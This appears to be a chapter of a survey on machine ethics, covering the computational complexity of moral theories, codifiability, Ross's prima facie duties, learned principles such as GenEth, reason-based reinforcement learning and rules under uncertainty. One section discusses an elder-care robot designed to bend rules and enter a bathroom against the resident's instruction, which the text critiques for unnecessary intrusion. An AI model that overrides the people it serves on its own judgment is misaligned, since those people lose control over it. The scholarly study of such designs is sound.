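The utilitarian check is more demanding because the program must compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done. This check is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as co-NP-complete problems, and computer scientists generally believe it is harder. One reason is that a better plan may be far too long to write out. Asimov's first law requires the same search for alternatives, since it forbids a robot to allow avoidable harm. In both trolley cases, the law permits no plan, because every option leaves someone dead whom another option would have saved.

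### Results across moral theories

Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, carried out a similar analysis for consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. It begins with a consequentialist agent that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that states the value of any option immediately. The agent therefore has complete knowledge of consequences. If it has to choose one action, it needs one question per action. If it can combine actions, the number of questions grows much faster, and faster still if the order matters:

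| Available actions | Combinations | Combinations in every possible order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | About 7 × 10³² |

At one question per second, 30 actions would take about 34 years even if their order did not matter. A computer that processed a billion questions per second would need about a second for 30 actions but more than 36 years for 60.

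Without the oracle, the agent has to predict the consequences itself. Stenseke collects results from computer science on this and other tasks that moral theories seem to require:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Calculate the exact probability of an outcome in an arbitrary network of causes | NP-hard, as is approximating it |
| Find the best policy when the agent can observe only part of its situation | PSPACE-complete over a limited period, undecidable over an unlimited one |
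| Find a stable set of strategies that gives a group the greatest total benefit | NP-hard |
| Decide whether a formula is valid in several common modal logics, the family that includes deontic logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Learn certain simple kinds of concept from examples, as a virtuous agent might | NP-hard |

NP-hard problems are also intractable if P ≠ NP. "Undecidable" is a stronger term, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs.

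Stenseke disputes the common view that deontology takes less computation than its rivals. A program can look up a rule almost instantly, but the result is reliable only if the program classifies the situation correctly and the rule gives the right answer in every situation of that kind. Somebody must already have done the work to ensure this.

The Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", can require information that is very hard to get. Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions, and everybody has 20 preferences. If the agent consults only its own preferences, it needs at most 200 checks. This takes little computation but gives poor results, since a judge who would hate to go to prison could never send anyone there. If the agent considers the preferences of 50 other people instead, it needs 10,000 checks. A computer can do these in a fraction of a second, but it first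 has to find out how each action would affect every preference of all 50 people.

### What "intractable" means in practice

Stenseke concludes from these results that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is true if a perfect machine has to find the best answer quickly in every case, however large. But no person could meet that standard either, and we can learn much less from the results about whether a machine can be good enough for a particular job.

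Complexity results describe the worst case as problems grow. If a home robot chooses among four actions, it has at most 64 ordered plans to compare, and an exponential method is adequate. Many large problems also have a structure that a program can exploit. Stenseke acknowledges both points, and adds that a problem can count as tractable and still take too long to solve in practice, for instance if the number of steps needed grows with the hundredth power of its size.

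Designers can also limit what the program can express. A defeasible deontic logic that Governatori and colleagues published in 2013 is tractable, but allows only simple statements, their negations, and obligations and permissions that apply to them. It cannot directly express a rule about "every patient", so the designer has to write a separate rule for each patient. Some methods of calculating probabilities are also fast if the network of causes is simple enough. The real causes may not be that simple, and a program that leaves out a connection to keep the network simple may reach a wrong answer.

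Another option is to accept an approximate answer. Stenseke points out that somebody then has to decide how far from the best answer is acceptable, which is partly a moral question. A plan that is 95% as good as the best one seems acceptable for delivering meals, but less so if the 5% shortfall means a patient dies. For some of the tasks in the table, even finding a good approximation is intractable.

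People often manage with rules of thumb, and a machine could work out such rules slowly in advance and store them. Stenseke calls reliance on inherited rules "optimistic conservatism", because it assumes that there are good reasons for the existing rules without comparing them with alternatives. A stored rule may also fail in a new situation, and the machine may not have time to check whether it does.

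A machine might also never reach a decision. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) raises this objection to machines that learn their principles, arguing that no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will finish. But engineers can write particular programs that are certain to finish, or stop any program after a set time. If they set a time limit, they also have to choose what the robot does when it runs out. Robot A would have abandoned both H and H2 by continuing towards its goal, but would probably have saved one of them by completing the rescue it had already started.

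## When principles are incomplete or in conflict

A robot with correct facts and plenty of time can still go wrong if its principles leave something out or conflict. Seo and Thorson (2022), in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, retell a story by the playwright Jean Kerr, who gave her three sons a list of rules before a dinner party, such as not to use the guest towels. The boys ate the daisies on the table, which no rule forbade.

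Kerr could have added a rule about daisies, but some critics argue that adding rules would never make the list complete. They give four reasons: moral knowledge does not reduce to rules, the moral significance of a fact changes from case to case, the words in the rules are vague, and people disagree about which rules are right. A reply to one of these objections often doesn't answer the others. For example, defining "harm" more precisely won't settle whether preventing harm matters more than freedom.

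### Codifiability and particularism

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued that a good person's outlook can't be turned into a code. However carefully someone writes the rules, cases will come up where applying them mechanically seems wrong. This can happen even if the writer hasn't changed their mind, because the rules may never have captured the writer's view.

The virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse pointed out that a complete moral code would work for anyone clever enough to follow it, whatever their character. We would then expect teenage prodigies in ethics, as in mathematics, but people don't usually go to clever teenagers for moral advice. In 2004, Julia Annas similarly criticized theories that treat moral decisions like instructions in a computer manual. The worry for machines is that a program can follow its rules perfectly without any of the understanding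 it would need in cases the rules don't cover.

The lack of moral prodigies is weaker evidence against a perfect moral code than it seems, because a teenager who had the code would still need years of experience to learn what humiliates a patient or what a family will later regret. Such a code might exist, but it would not help a robot much, since a robot lacks that experience too.

In *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, Song and Yeung (2022) distinguish the claim that ethics can't be codified even in principle from the weaker claim that people can't turn it into a workable program. Even utilitarianism, which has only one principle, is hard to program because it requires forecasts and values.

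Bringsjord and Govindarajulu take the opposite view in Nallur, Dennis and colleagues' *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, arguing that every credible ethical principle is a declarative statement, so machine learning alone cannot automate ethics. Their argument supports giving machines some stated principles, but it does not show that any finite list of principles is complete.

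McDowell's argument allows that each moral consideration might always count the same way, and that only their combination cannot be captured by rules. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, went further and held that a fact that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but not if the friend stole it from a library. Similarly, the falsehood of a statement normally counts against making it, but not when Ms Lee and the robot are playing a card game that involves bluffing. Dancy concluded in 2004 that moral thought does not depend on a suitable supply of principles.

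A designer can reply by writing exceptions into the rules. John Horty, whose logic of agency the hospital robots used, argued that reasons can vary in the way Dancy described and still come from general principles, as long as those principles are defaults. Defaults are another name for defeasible rules. A further rule can then cancel the duty to return borrowed things when they are stolen. This works for any example a particularist gives, because giving the example identifies the exception. But when nobody has thought of an exception, the robot will apply its default as usual.

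### Vague terms and lasting disagreement

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated vagueness with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Moral rules have the same problem. Seo and Thorson give the example "Avoid being violent when possible", which leaves open whether shouting at people or restraining them is violent.

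A designer might add a rule for applying the first rule, but that rule will also contain words that need interpreting. Seo and Thorson, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, argue that whether someone follows a rule correctly depends on the practice of a community. If a diner miscalculates a tip, other people can point out the mistake, but for moral rules there may be no agreed community whose judgment counts.

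Designers can remove the vagueness by stipulating a precise definition. If they define a vehicle as anything with a motor, the reasoner will always give an answer, but it will ban electric wheelchairs and admit a horse and cart. A better approach is to define the clear cases on both sides and have the robot consult a person about the rest, as the reporting version of the penicillin program does when it lacks a fact. Somebody still has to decide where the clear cases end, but a mistake there may lead only to an unnecessary call to a nurse. Engineers can therefore do more about vagueness than about the other three problems.

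Even if utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists each produced a complete and precise code, the designer would still have to choose one. Song and Yeung observe that nobody has convincingly shown that one theory defeats the others. A moral program lacks the clear victory conditions of a chess program. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, there is no consensus even on which theory suits a particular domain.

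Designers may not need to agree on a moral theory when the competing theories recommend the same action. Utilitarians and Kantians both approve of the woman who steps in on the subway, and a robot could act on that judgment without its designers settling why it is right. This approach doesn't work when the theories recommend different actions, as they do when someone can stop the trolley by pushing a man in front of it.

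### Ross's prima facie duties

Duties accepted by a single person can also conflict. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed seven kinds of duty: to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, repay kindness, distribute goods justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid injuring people. Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that each one binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. A person's duty proper is what they ought to do once all of these duties have been weighed.

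On this account, only prima facie duties conflict, so a conflict between them does not make the same act both obligatory and forbidden, as Chisholm's paradox does. The weaker duty still has moral force after it is overridden. Someone who breaks a promise in order to help an accident victim acts rightly, but ought to make it up to the person who was relying on the promise.

Ross thought that the duty not to injure people is usually stricter than the duty to help them, but he gave no general ranking of duties. He held that when duties conflict in a particular case, people can have only a "probable opinion" about what they ought to do. A programmer can therefore take a list of duties from Ross, but not a procedure for choosing between them.

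### One patient and three methods

Suppose Ms Lee refuses an antibiotic, and without it her infection will probably become serious. The robot can accept her refusal, talk to her again or mix the drug into her food. The designers score each option from −2 to 2 on two duties, and decide that protection from harm counts one and a half times as much as respect for her choice:

| Option | Respect for her choice | Protection from harm | Weighted total |
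|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Talk to her again | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mix the drug into her food | −2 | 2 | 1 |

Three common methods give three different answers:

- A fixed ranking that puts respect first selects accepting the refusal. The scores for harm would matter only if two options tied on respect.
- The numerical weights select mixing the drug into her food.
- A nurse who judges the case individually asks Ms Lee why she refused. She explains that an antibiotic once made her sick, and she thinks this is the same one. The nurse talks to her again and offers a different drug.

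The ranking would give the same answer if she were about to die, because no amount of harm can outweigh the higher duty. The weighted method does take the amount of harm into account, but its answer depends heavily on the scores. With the scores in the table, talking to her again never wins outright, whatever weight the designers choose. If they scored it 0 for respect instead of −1, on the grounds that a polite question hardly infringes her freedom, its total would rise to 1.5 and it would win.

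The nurse does better by considering Ms Lee's reason for refusing, which is not in the table. The designers could add it, but only if they realised that it mattered. Individual judgment has disadvantages too, since another nurse might decide differently and neither would leave a derivation for anyone to check.

### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes GenEth, a program that infers a principle to fit ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. It uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces readable rules from positive and negative examples.

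In one of their examples, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. Its duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Suppose the driver keeps drifting out of the lane and the road ahead is clear. Taking control scores 1 for lane-keeping and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver in charge scores −1 for lane-keeping and 1 for autonomy. Taking control is the preferred action, so the program subtracts the second set of scores from the first and records the result, +2 for lane-keeping and −2 for autonomy, as a positive example. It then reverses the signs to get a negative example.

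The training set has six cases:

| Situation | Preferred action | Its score minus the other action's score |
|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | Autonomy +2 |
| The driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | Lane +2, autonomy −2 |
| The driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | Autonomy +2, speed −2, harm +2 |
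| The driver starts to brake for a hay bale, with another vehicle close behind | Take control | Collision +1, autonomy −2, harm +4 |
| The driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | Autonomy −2, speed +4 |
| The driver has not braked for a person ahead | Take control | Autonomy −2, harm +2 |

The program starts with the principle that every action is preferable to every other. It then adds conditions until the principle covers all six positive examples and none of the negative ones. On the resulting principle, one action is preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions:

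- It scores at least 1 point higher on staying in lane.
- It scores at least 1 point higher on preventing collisions.
- It scores at least 1 point higher on preventing harm.
- It scores at least 1 point higher on speed, and no more than 1 point lower on harm.
- It scores no more than 1 point lower on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

The limit on harm in the fourth condition comes from the hospital case, where slowing the car down would have endangered the passenger.

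Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might meet. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the automatic control would keep the car in its lane. Taking control is preferable under the principle's first condition, which sets no limit on harm, but leaving the driver in control is preferable under the third, so the principle ranks each action above the other. This happens because no training case involved a conflict between staying in the lane and someone's safety. Their scheme lets the system choose any of the actions that share the top rank, so it might well steer back towards the child.

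One more training case would fix this, and GenEth can sometimes show where a case is missing. If two cases have identical scores but ethicists give them opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicists must then add a duty or use a finer scale to tell the cases apart. This is a practical way to discover that a vocabulary is too small, but only if somebody enters both cases.

The learned principle can also be informative. MedEthEx, the earlier medical adviser, used four cases to learn when a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. It learned that the worker should do so if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or a severe loss of benefit. Ms Lee's refusal rests on a mistake about the drug, so this principle leads to the same conclusion as the nurse's, though the program has to be told that she is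 mistaken.

Anderson and Anderson tested principles from four domains by putting 28 questions to five ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five, who worked on the project, agreed with the system every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, so the test is weaker evidence of how the system handles new situations.

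The ethicists disagreed most about whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive area and should not make any decisions where ethicists lack a consensus.

Song and Yeung object that Ross's theory is as contested as its rivals, and that a learned ranking may be opaque and may reproduce ordinary people's prejudices. The point about Ross is fair, but GenEth is not opaque, because it displays its principle in readable clauses and links each clause to the cases behind it. Its verdicts also come from ethicists rather than the general public, though ethicists can be prejudiced too.

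### Keeping machines to easy cases

Some defenders of top-down design would use it only in settings where the moral answers are largely uncontroversial. They accept that a machine that follows a manual lacks moral wisdom, but argue that this lack matters only if people want the machine to replace human judgment in hard cases, and that a machine that reliably gets easy cases right is still useful. Anderson and Anderson add that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other.

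Restricting a robot to settings where people agree on what it should do is the best available answer to the problem of disagreement, but hard cases can still arise there without warning. Reminding patients to take their medicine is uncontroversial until one of them refuses. The robot then has to recognise that the case has become hard, which it can do only if its vocabulary includes whatever made it hard. Restricting the setting helps most when the robot can quickly hand such cases to a person.

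### A robot that bends its rules

People sometimes break a rule to help somebody, which the management researcher Elizabeth Morrison called pro-social rule breaking. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) proposed giving AI systems the same ability and tested the idea in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-Care Robot Environment* (2023).

In one simulation, a robot follows an elderly resident, who lives alone, and records the resident's daily activities. The resident goes into the bathroom and tells the robot not to follow. The robot can stay outside, go in or leave to recharge its battery.

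Ramanayake and Nallur compared three designs. One always obeys its rules, including the instruction to stay out. Another adds up scores for the resident's autonomy and well-being and the robot's own availability. The rule-bending design starts from the rules, but also consults a store of past cases with expert opinions, which an experienced care practitioner checked. It finds the most similar cases, and may break a rule if the experts approved of doing so and the benefit fits its priorities. The times in the table run from the start of the simulation:

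| What the resident does | Fixed rules | Added scores | Rule bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes out after 10 minutes, as usual | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Never comes out | Stays out | Goes in after about 2 hours 15 minutes | Goes in after about 21 minutes |
| Comes out after 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in after about 21 minutes |

Rule bending could save the life of a resident who has collapsed. In the last row, however, the resident was fine and the robot intruded unnecessarily. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge this and attribute it to the robot's inability to see into the bathroom. The robot had the same information in both cases when it decided to go in, so no method of weighing duties could have produced the right decision in both.

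The comparison also favours rule bending in two ways. The designers deliberately gave the robot imperfect rules, with no limit on how long it should wait. A rule that let it enter after 15 minutes would have produced much the same behaviour. They also set the rule-bending robot's priorities to 9 for well-being and 3 for autonomy, but weighted the two equally in the robot that adds up scores. Some of the difference between the robots may therefore come from these settings. None of the designs could knock on the door or call out, because their list of possible actions did not include either.

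In a position paper with colleagues, Nallur proposes that a robot facing a conflict between principles should follow the one that the people immediately affected prefer. This suits a resident who lives alone and has stated a preference in advance, but it helps less when a daughter wants the robot's camera on and her father wants it off. Nallur also concedes that a machine able to set aside one way of reasoning could set aside all of them. A proof that a robot obeys its rules gives little assurance if the robot may break them, so designers who want both proof and flexibility would have to separate the rules it may break from those it may not.

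### Learning reasons from a judge's corrections

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, has a robot learn its principles one correction at a time. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Many designs add moral rewards, so the sizes of the rewards fix the trade-offs between duties. Dargasz uses rewards only to teach the robot how to carry out a task, and uses Horty's theory of reasons to decide which duties apply.

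In this theory, a reason is the condition of a default rule. The example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. Somebody standing on the bridge is a reason not to push, and somebody in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot begins with no moral rules and repeats these steps:

1. It receives a list of the morally relevant facts, such as "there is a person in the water".
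2. It finds the rules whose conditions hold, and checks whether any single action would satisfy all the resulting duties.
3. If the duties conflict, it follows the higher-ranked rule. If the rules have no ranking, it picks one at random, to avoid paralysis.
4. A duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, hands control to a network trained for that task. A duty to avoid something only filters out the forbidden actions, and the robot continues with its delivery.
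5. If a "moral judge" disapproves of what the robot did, the judge names the duty it should have followed and the fact that was the reason for it.
6. The robot adds this rule if it is new, and ranks it above the rules it has just acted on.

Suppose the robot continues its delivery while someone drowns. The judge replies that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds this as its first rule. Later, someone on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person, and the robot happens to follow the duty not to push. The judge again replies that there was reason to attempt a rescue, and from then on the robot gives the duty to rescue priority over the duty not to push.

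People can easily give this kind of correction because they naturally criticise each other by citing reasons, and anyone can read the resulting rules. But the ranking applies to every later conflict with the same listed facts, regardless of whether one person is drowning or five, or how likely the robot is to knock someone off the bridge. Ms Lee's case shows the weakness of a fixed ranking, and learning the ranking from individual cases does not remove it.

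Dargasz's update procedure also adds rules and rankings but never removes them. If a judge favoured the rescue in one conflict and the person on the bridge in another, each rule would end up ranked above the other. The robot also makes a new random choice at every step, so it could alternate between the two duties until a judge has ranked them, much as Winfield's robot A turned from one robot to the other and saved neither.

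Dargasz tested a prototype in simulated grid worlds with up to three bridges. The prototype learned both reasons from feedback and acted on the duties it derived. The filter that prevents pushing can block only one action at a time. That was enough in these worlds, but it would not be enough if people stood both in front of the robot and behind it.

The judge in the experiments was another program that already contained both reasons and their ranking. It always defined a proper rescue as taking the shortest path to whoever fell in first. The tests therefore show that the robot can recover two rules and their order from a consistent judge, but not what it would learn from people who disagree or change their minds.

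Dargasz suggests that a group of the system's stakeholders could act as the judge, and argues that the design needs no prior agreement on a moral theory. The group must still agree on each correction, and the robot's reasoning can be no better than theirs. The judge can cite only facts that the designers have labelled. For example, the judge may think that the rescue should wait because the person on the bridge is carrying a baby. If there is no label for the baby, the judge can cite only the person on the bridge, and the robot will learn to put anyone standing there ahead of anyone who is drowning.

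## Applying moral rules under uncertainty

Dargasz's robot receives its facts as plain statements, such as "there is a person in the water". Images from a real camera are more likely to support a weaker claim, such as a 0.7 probability that the shape in the water is a person. A rule about people in the water doesn't specify what the robot should do at that probability. Similarly, a rule against harming patients doesn't specify whether to give a drug that harms one patient in 10,000.

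Suppose a rule is absolute, meaning that it holds whatever the consequences, and let p be the probability that an action breaks it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to extend the rule to uncertain cases:

| Policy | The rule forbids an action if | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | p > 0 | It forbids almost everything |
| Maximal tolerance | p = 1 | It almost never applies |
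| Threshold | p > t, for some limit t between 0 and 1 | It can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both |

### Forbidding any chance of a violation

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's argument that zero tolerance is far too restrictive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving a car in a town, which very slightly raises the risk of death for everyone who lives there. If people had a duty to avoid every such increase, society could not function. Huemer's example is a duty to keep promises. Whatever someone does, there is a tiny chance that it breaks a promise they have forgotten, so zero tolerance would make every action wrong.

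A hospital robot would face the same difficulty in deciding whether to give Ms Lee penicillin. The drug might harm her, but so might leaving her infection untreated. If the rule against harm covers omissions and allows no risk, the robot has no permitted option.

Maximal tolerance makes the rule useless, because hardly anything is completely certain. A robot could give a drug that was 99.9% likely to kill the patient if the expected benefits to other people were large enough.

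### Why a threshold fails when acts are combined

The obvious compromise is to forbid an action only when it is likely enough to violate a rule. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) discusses a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person but sometimes permissible to kill an attacker, a threshold of 0.95 would allow the shot only if the skier was at least 95% likely to be an attacker.

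Suppose two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people, and each is 96% likely to be an attacker. Each shot passes the test on its own. But if the two probabilities are independent, the chance that both skiers are attackers is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, which is below the threshold. The test therefore permits shooting either skier but forbids shooting both, even though the second shot would save ten more people. This violates a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": someone may do both A and B if they may do each whether or not they do the other.

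The conflict disappears if the skiers are working together, so that either both are attackers or neither is, because the joint probability then stays at 0.96. A robot would therefore need to know how the facts are connected as well as how probable each one is.

Machines are especially prone to this problem because they repeat the same action many times. Suppose each dose that a robot gives has an independent 0.1% chance of harming the patient. Each dose is well within a 5% limit, but after 52 doses the chance that the robot has harmed somebody is above 5%. Huemer makes a similar point about courts. If it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent, a court that required certainty could never convict anyone. A court that convicted 1,000 people, each 99% likely to be guilty, would punish about ten innocent people on average.

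Any particular limit is also hard to justify. Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so a tradition that sets no minimum size for harms that are certain can hardly set a minimum probability for those that are uncertain. Designers might want a higher limit for actions with greater benefits, but Hansson warned that this could turn the rule into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

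Designers still use thresholds. *NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) proposes an architecture in which a reasoning layer excludes actions that violate its ethical principles or are sufficiently likely to do so. *NAEL* does not specify the threshold.

### Replies to the threshold problem

One reply is to apply the limit to the total risk of everything an agent plans to do, instead of to each act. This removes the contradiction, because whether someone may shoot one skier now depends on what else they plan to do. But a robot with a 5% limit would have to refuse the 52nd patient a dose it gave the first 51, for reasons that have nothing to do with that patient.

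Another reply uses the doctrine of double effect. If the absolute rule forbids only intentional harm, zero tolerance becomes less demanding, because people may be certain of their intentions even when they can't predict the results. For example, a pilot who bombs a military target may be certain of not intending to kill civilians. Huemer reports that Smith and Jackson doubt anyone can be completely certain of their intentions, since some might be unconscious. He thinks a rule about conscious intentions might avoid this problem, but he raises a more serious one: the agent may not know whether the intended victim is innocent. Someone who shoots the skier certainly intends to, but may not know whether the skier is innocent. In a program like HERA, the modeller lists the intentions, so they aren't in doubt, but the skier's innocence still would be.

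The philosopher Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, looks for the mistake in the idea of risk, distinguishing risk based on probability from risk based on what is normal. A rule that forbade only actions that would cause harm in normal circumstances would allow ordinary driving. If it allowed each of two acts, it could also allow both together, as long as the same circumstances were normal for both. But a designer would have to define normal circumstances for the robot, which is much like listing every exception to a rule.

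The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating the right not to be exposed to risk as a prima facie right. Other considerations can override it if the exposure is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed. Drivers, for instance, accept risks from one another in exchange for being able to drive. This approach explains better than any numerical limit why driving is acceptable, but the rule is no longer absolute, and somebody has to judge whether the system is fair.

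Designers could also drop the rules and maximise expected utility, which needs no threshold. But according to the encyclopedia, this also has unattractive results. For example, it favours exposing one person to a 90% chance of death over exposing 100 people to a 1% chance each, because the expected number of deaths is 0.9 instead of 1. Many researchers have therefore looked for ways to handle uncertainty that are compatible with rules.

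### Reasoning about what the machine knows

A machine can sometimes avoid a gamble by finding out more before it acts. Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus*, build this into the reasoning itself. The situation calculus is a logic in which each action leads from one situation to another. An extension by Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque adds a relation K(s′, s), which means that in situation s, the agent considers s′ possible. Knowledge is then truth in all the possible situations:

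```
Knows(p, s)  exactly when  p is true in every s′ such that K(s′, s)
```

Some actions change only what the agent knows. If a robot checks whether p is true, it rules out the situations inconsistent with the result.

Pagnucco and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that cannot stop in time for a pedestrian. It can go straight on, which will kill the pedestrian, or swerve into a side road on the left. The car doesn't know that two people are crossing the side road, but it can look left before it decides. If it considers just two possibilities, the number of deaths is:

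| Plan | Side road empty | Two people in the side road |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 1 | 1 |
| Swerve without looking | 0 | 2 |
| Look left, then choose | 0 | 1 |

Looking first is at least as good as either of the other plans in both cases, so the car can choose it without using probabilities. It then detects that the side road is occupied and goes straight. Unlike the permissive penicillin program, which never looked for a missing fact, this program can plan to find it.

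Pagnucco and colleagues propose two consequentialist tests. One compares only the final outcomes that achieve the agent's goal, and the other evaluates all sequences of actions that lead to the goal. They add duties by giving dutiful actions a higher priority and implement the system in answer set programming.

The method needs a list of the possible situations, a reliable sensor and a way of scoring outcomes. If the designers left people in the side road off the list, the logic will count the car as knowing that the road is empty, even when it isn't. The logic also offers little help when there is no time to look. Going straight kills one person, while swerving kills two or none, so the better choice depends on how likely the side road is to be occupied. K can't represent that likelihood because it treats each situation only as possible or impossible.

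With this method, an explanation has to include what the agent knew. For example, "swerving was forbidden" becomes "the car went straight because it had looked left and knew that two people were there". People can then also object that a car swerved without looking when it had time to look.

### Weighing arguments from every possible case

Looking would not help the care robot of Baum and colleagues, which never learns what a request is for and so cannot apply its moral filter. Baum and colleagues therefore replace the filter with a procedure that weighs arguments:

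1. The robot lists every state of the world that fits what it knows. For each state and each principle that applies in it, the robot builds an argument of the form "if this is the case, this principle permits these options".
2. It multiplies the probability of the state by a weight for the principle. This gives the strength of the argument, and the strength of an option is the sum over all the arguments that permit it.
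3. It adds each option's expected utility, which covers the robot's ordinary goals, and chooses the option with the highest total.

As a formula, the robot chooses the option that maximises

```
Σ P(state | θ) × weight(principle)  +  expected utility(option)
```

where θ is what the robot knows and the sum covers every argument that permits the option.

Suppose the robot has enough energy to answer a request but not to return to its charging station afterwards. The request has a 10% chance of being an emergency and a 60% chance of being trivial. In the remaining cases neither principle applies. The weights and utilities here are invented for illustration:

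| | Answer | Recharge |
|---|---|---|
| Principle about emergencies (weight 10, probability 0.1) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Principle about trivial requests (weight 1, probability 0.6) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The robot answers. If the chance of an emergency were 5%, with everything else in the table unchanged, the total for answering would fall to 0.7 and the robot would recharge. In about one such case in 20, it would leave a patient who needed resuscitation. Baum and colleagues accept this consequence. They say nobody could verify that such a robot would always attempt a rescue when there was the smallest hope. They describe its behaviour as justifiable, though perhaps not "verifiably 'ethical'". For autonomous weapons and other dangerous systems, they think people need firmer guarantees, and would let the moral filter override everything else even if the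 machine sometimes had to stop.

The number of states to consider is at most the product of the numbers of values that the unknown variables can take:

| What the robot doesn't know | Possible states | Arguments, if four principles apply in each |
|---|---|---|
| One request with five possible tasks | 5 | 20 |
| Three such requests | 125 | 500 |
| Three requests, and whether each patient has an allergy | 1,000 | 4,000 |
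| The same, plus ten more yes-or-no facts | 1,024,000 | 4,096,000 |

Baum and colleagues define one argument for each pair of a state and an applicable principle, so the number of arguments is a sum over the states, as in the table. Their printed formula incorrectly uses a product, which would be enormous even for three requests. They note that if some variables have infinitely many values, as they may, the robot would need a shortcut, such as considering only the most probable or important states. A shortcut based on probability alone could leave out a rare emergency.

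The robot still needs all the relevant variables, justified probabilities for the unknown ones, and a weight for every principle. Baum and colleagues assume that the probabilities come from something like past statistics and leave cases without any probabilities to future work. The weights are harder to justify. A ranking of principles determines which weight is larger but not by how much, and in the example a weight of 8 for emergencies instead of 10 would have made the robot recharge. An infinite weight would keep the emergency principle from being outweighed, but then even the slightest chance of an emergency would determine what the robot does, as under zero tolerance. Because strengths are added up, a concern expressed by two differently worded principles also counts twice.

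The verdict also depends on how moral strength is combined with ordinary utility. Suppose one option has a moral strength of 18 and a utility of 3, and another has 10 for both. Adding the numbers favours the first option, 21 to 20, but multiplying them favours the second, 100 to 54. Baum and colleagues, who give this example, prefer addition because they think of reasons as forces, though they leave the question open.

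The robot stores the arguments and their strengths, so a person can recalculate its decision. It might explain, "I recharged because the request was probably trivial, and a 5% chance of an emergency was not enough to outweigh that." The patient's daughter can dispute the 5% or the weight. She could refute a proof by finding one false premise, but here she also has to show that the error was large enough to change the total.

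### Defending a choice after each outcome

Hansson proposed a different procedure, hypothetical retrospection, in which the decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the choice was defensible given what they knew at the time. In one of Hansson's examples, someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If they toss the coin and lose, they can defend the choice because they had a good chance of something much better. If they take the apple, they have to admit they gave up that chance. The procedure therefore recommends tossing the coin.

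Kolker and colleagues turned this into a program. For every possible outcome of every action, the program creates an argument that the action was acceptable. An argument for one action attacks an argument for another if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did the other outcome violate a moral principle that this one did not?
- Was the other action more likely to violate that principle?

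A utilitarian asks which outcome has greater utility and which action had greater expected utility. An action's acceptability is the total probability of its outcomes that have unattacked arguments, and the program chooses the action with the highest acceptability.

The procedure gives a sensible answer in Ms Lee's case, where zero tolerance gave none. Suppose penicillin has a 1% chance of harming her and leaving the infection untreated has a 20% chance. If the robot withholds the drug and she is harmed, the argument for withholding it fails, because giving it could have avoided the harm and was less likely to cause any. If the robot gives her the drug and she is harmed, the argument for giving it still holds, because withholding it was riskier. Giving the drug therefore has an acceptability of 1, and withholding it has 0.8. Because the procedure compares the available actions, nobody has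 to choose a threshold.

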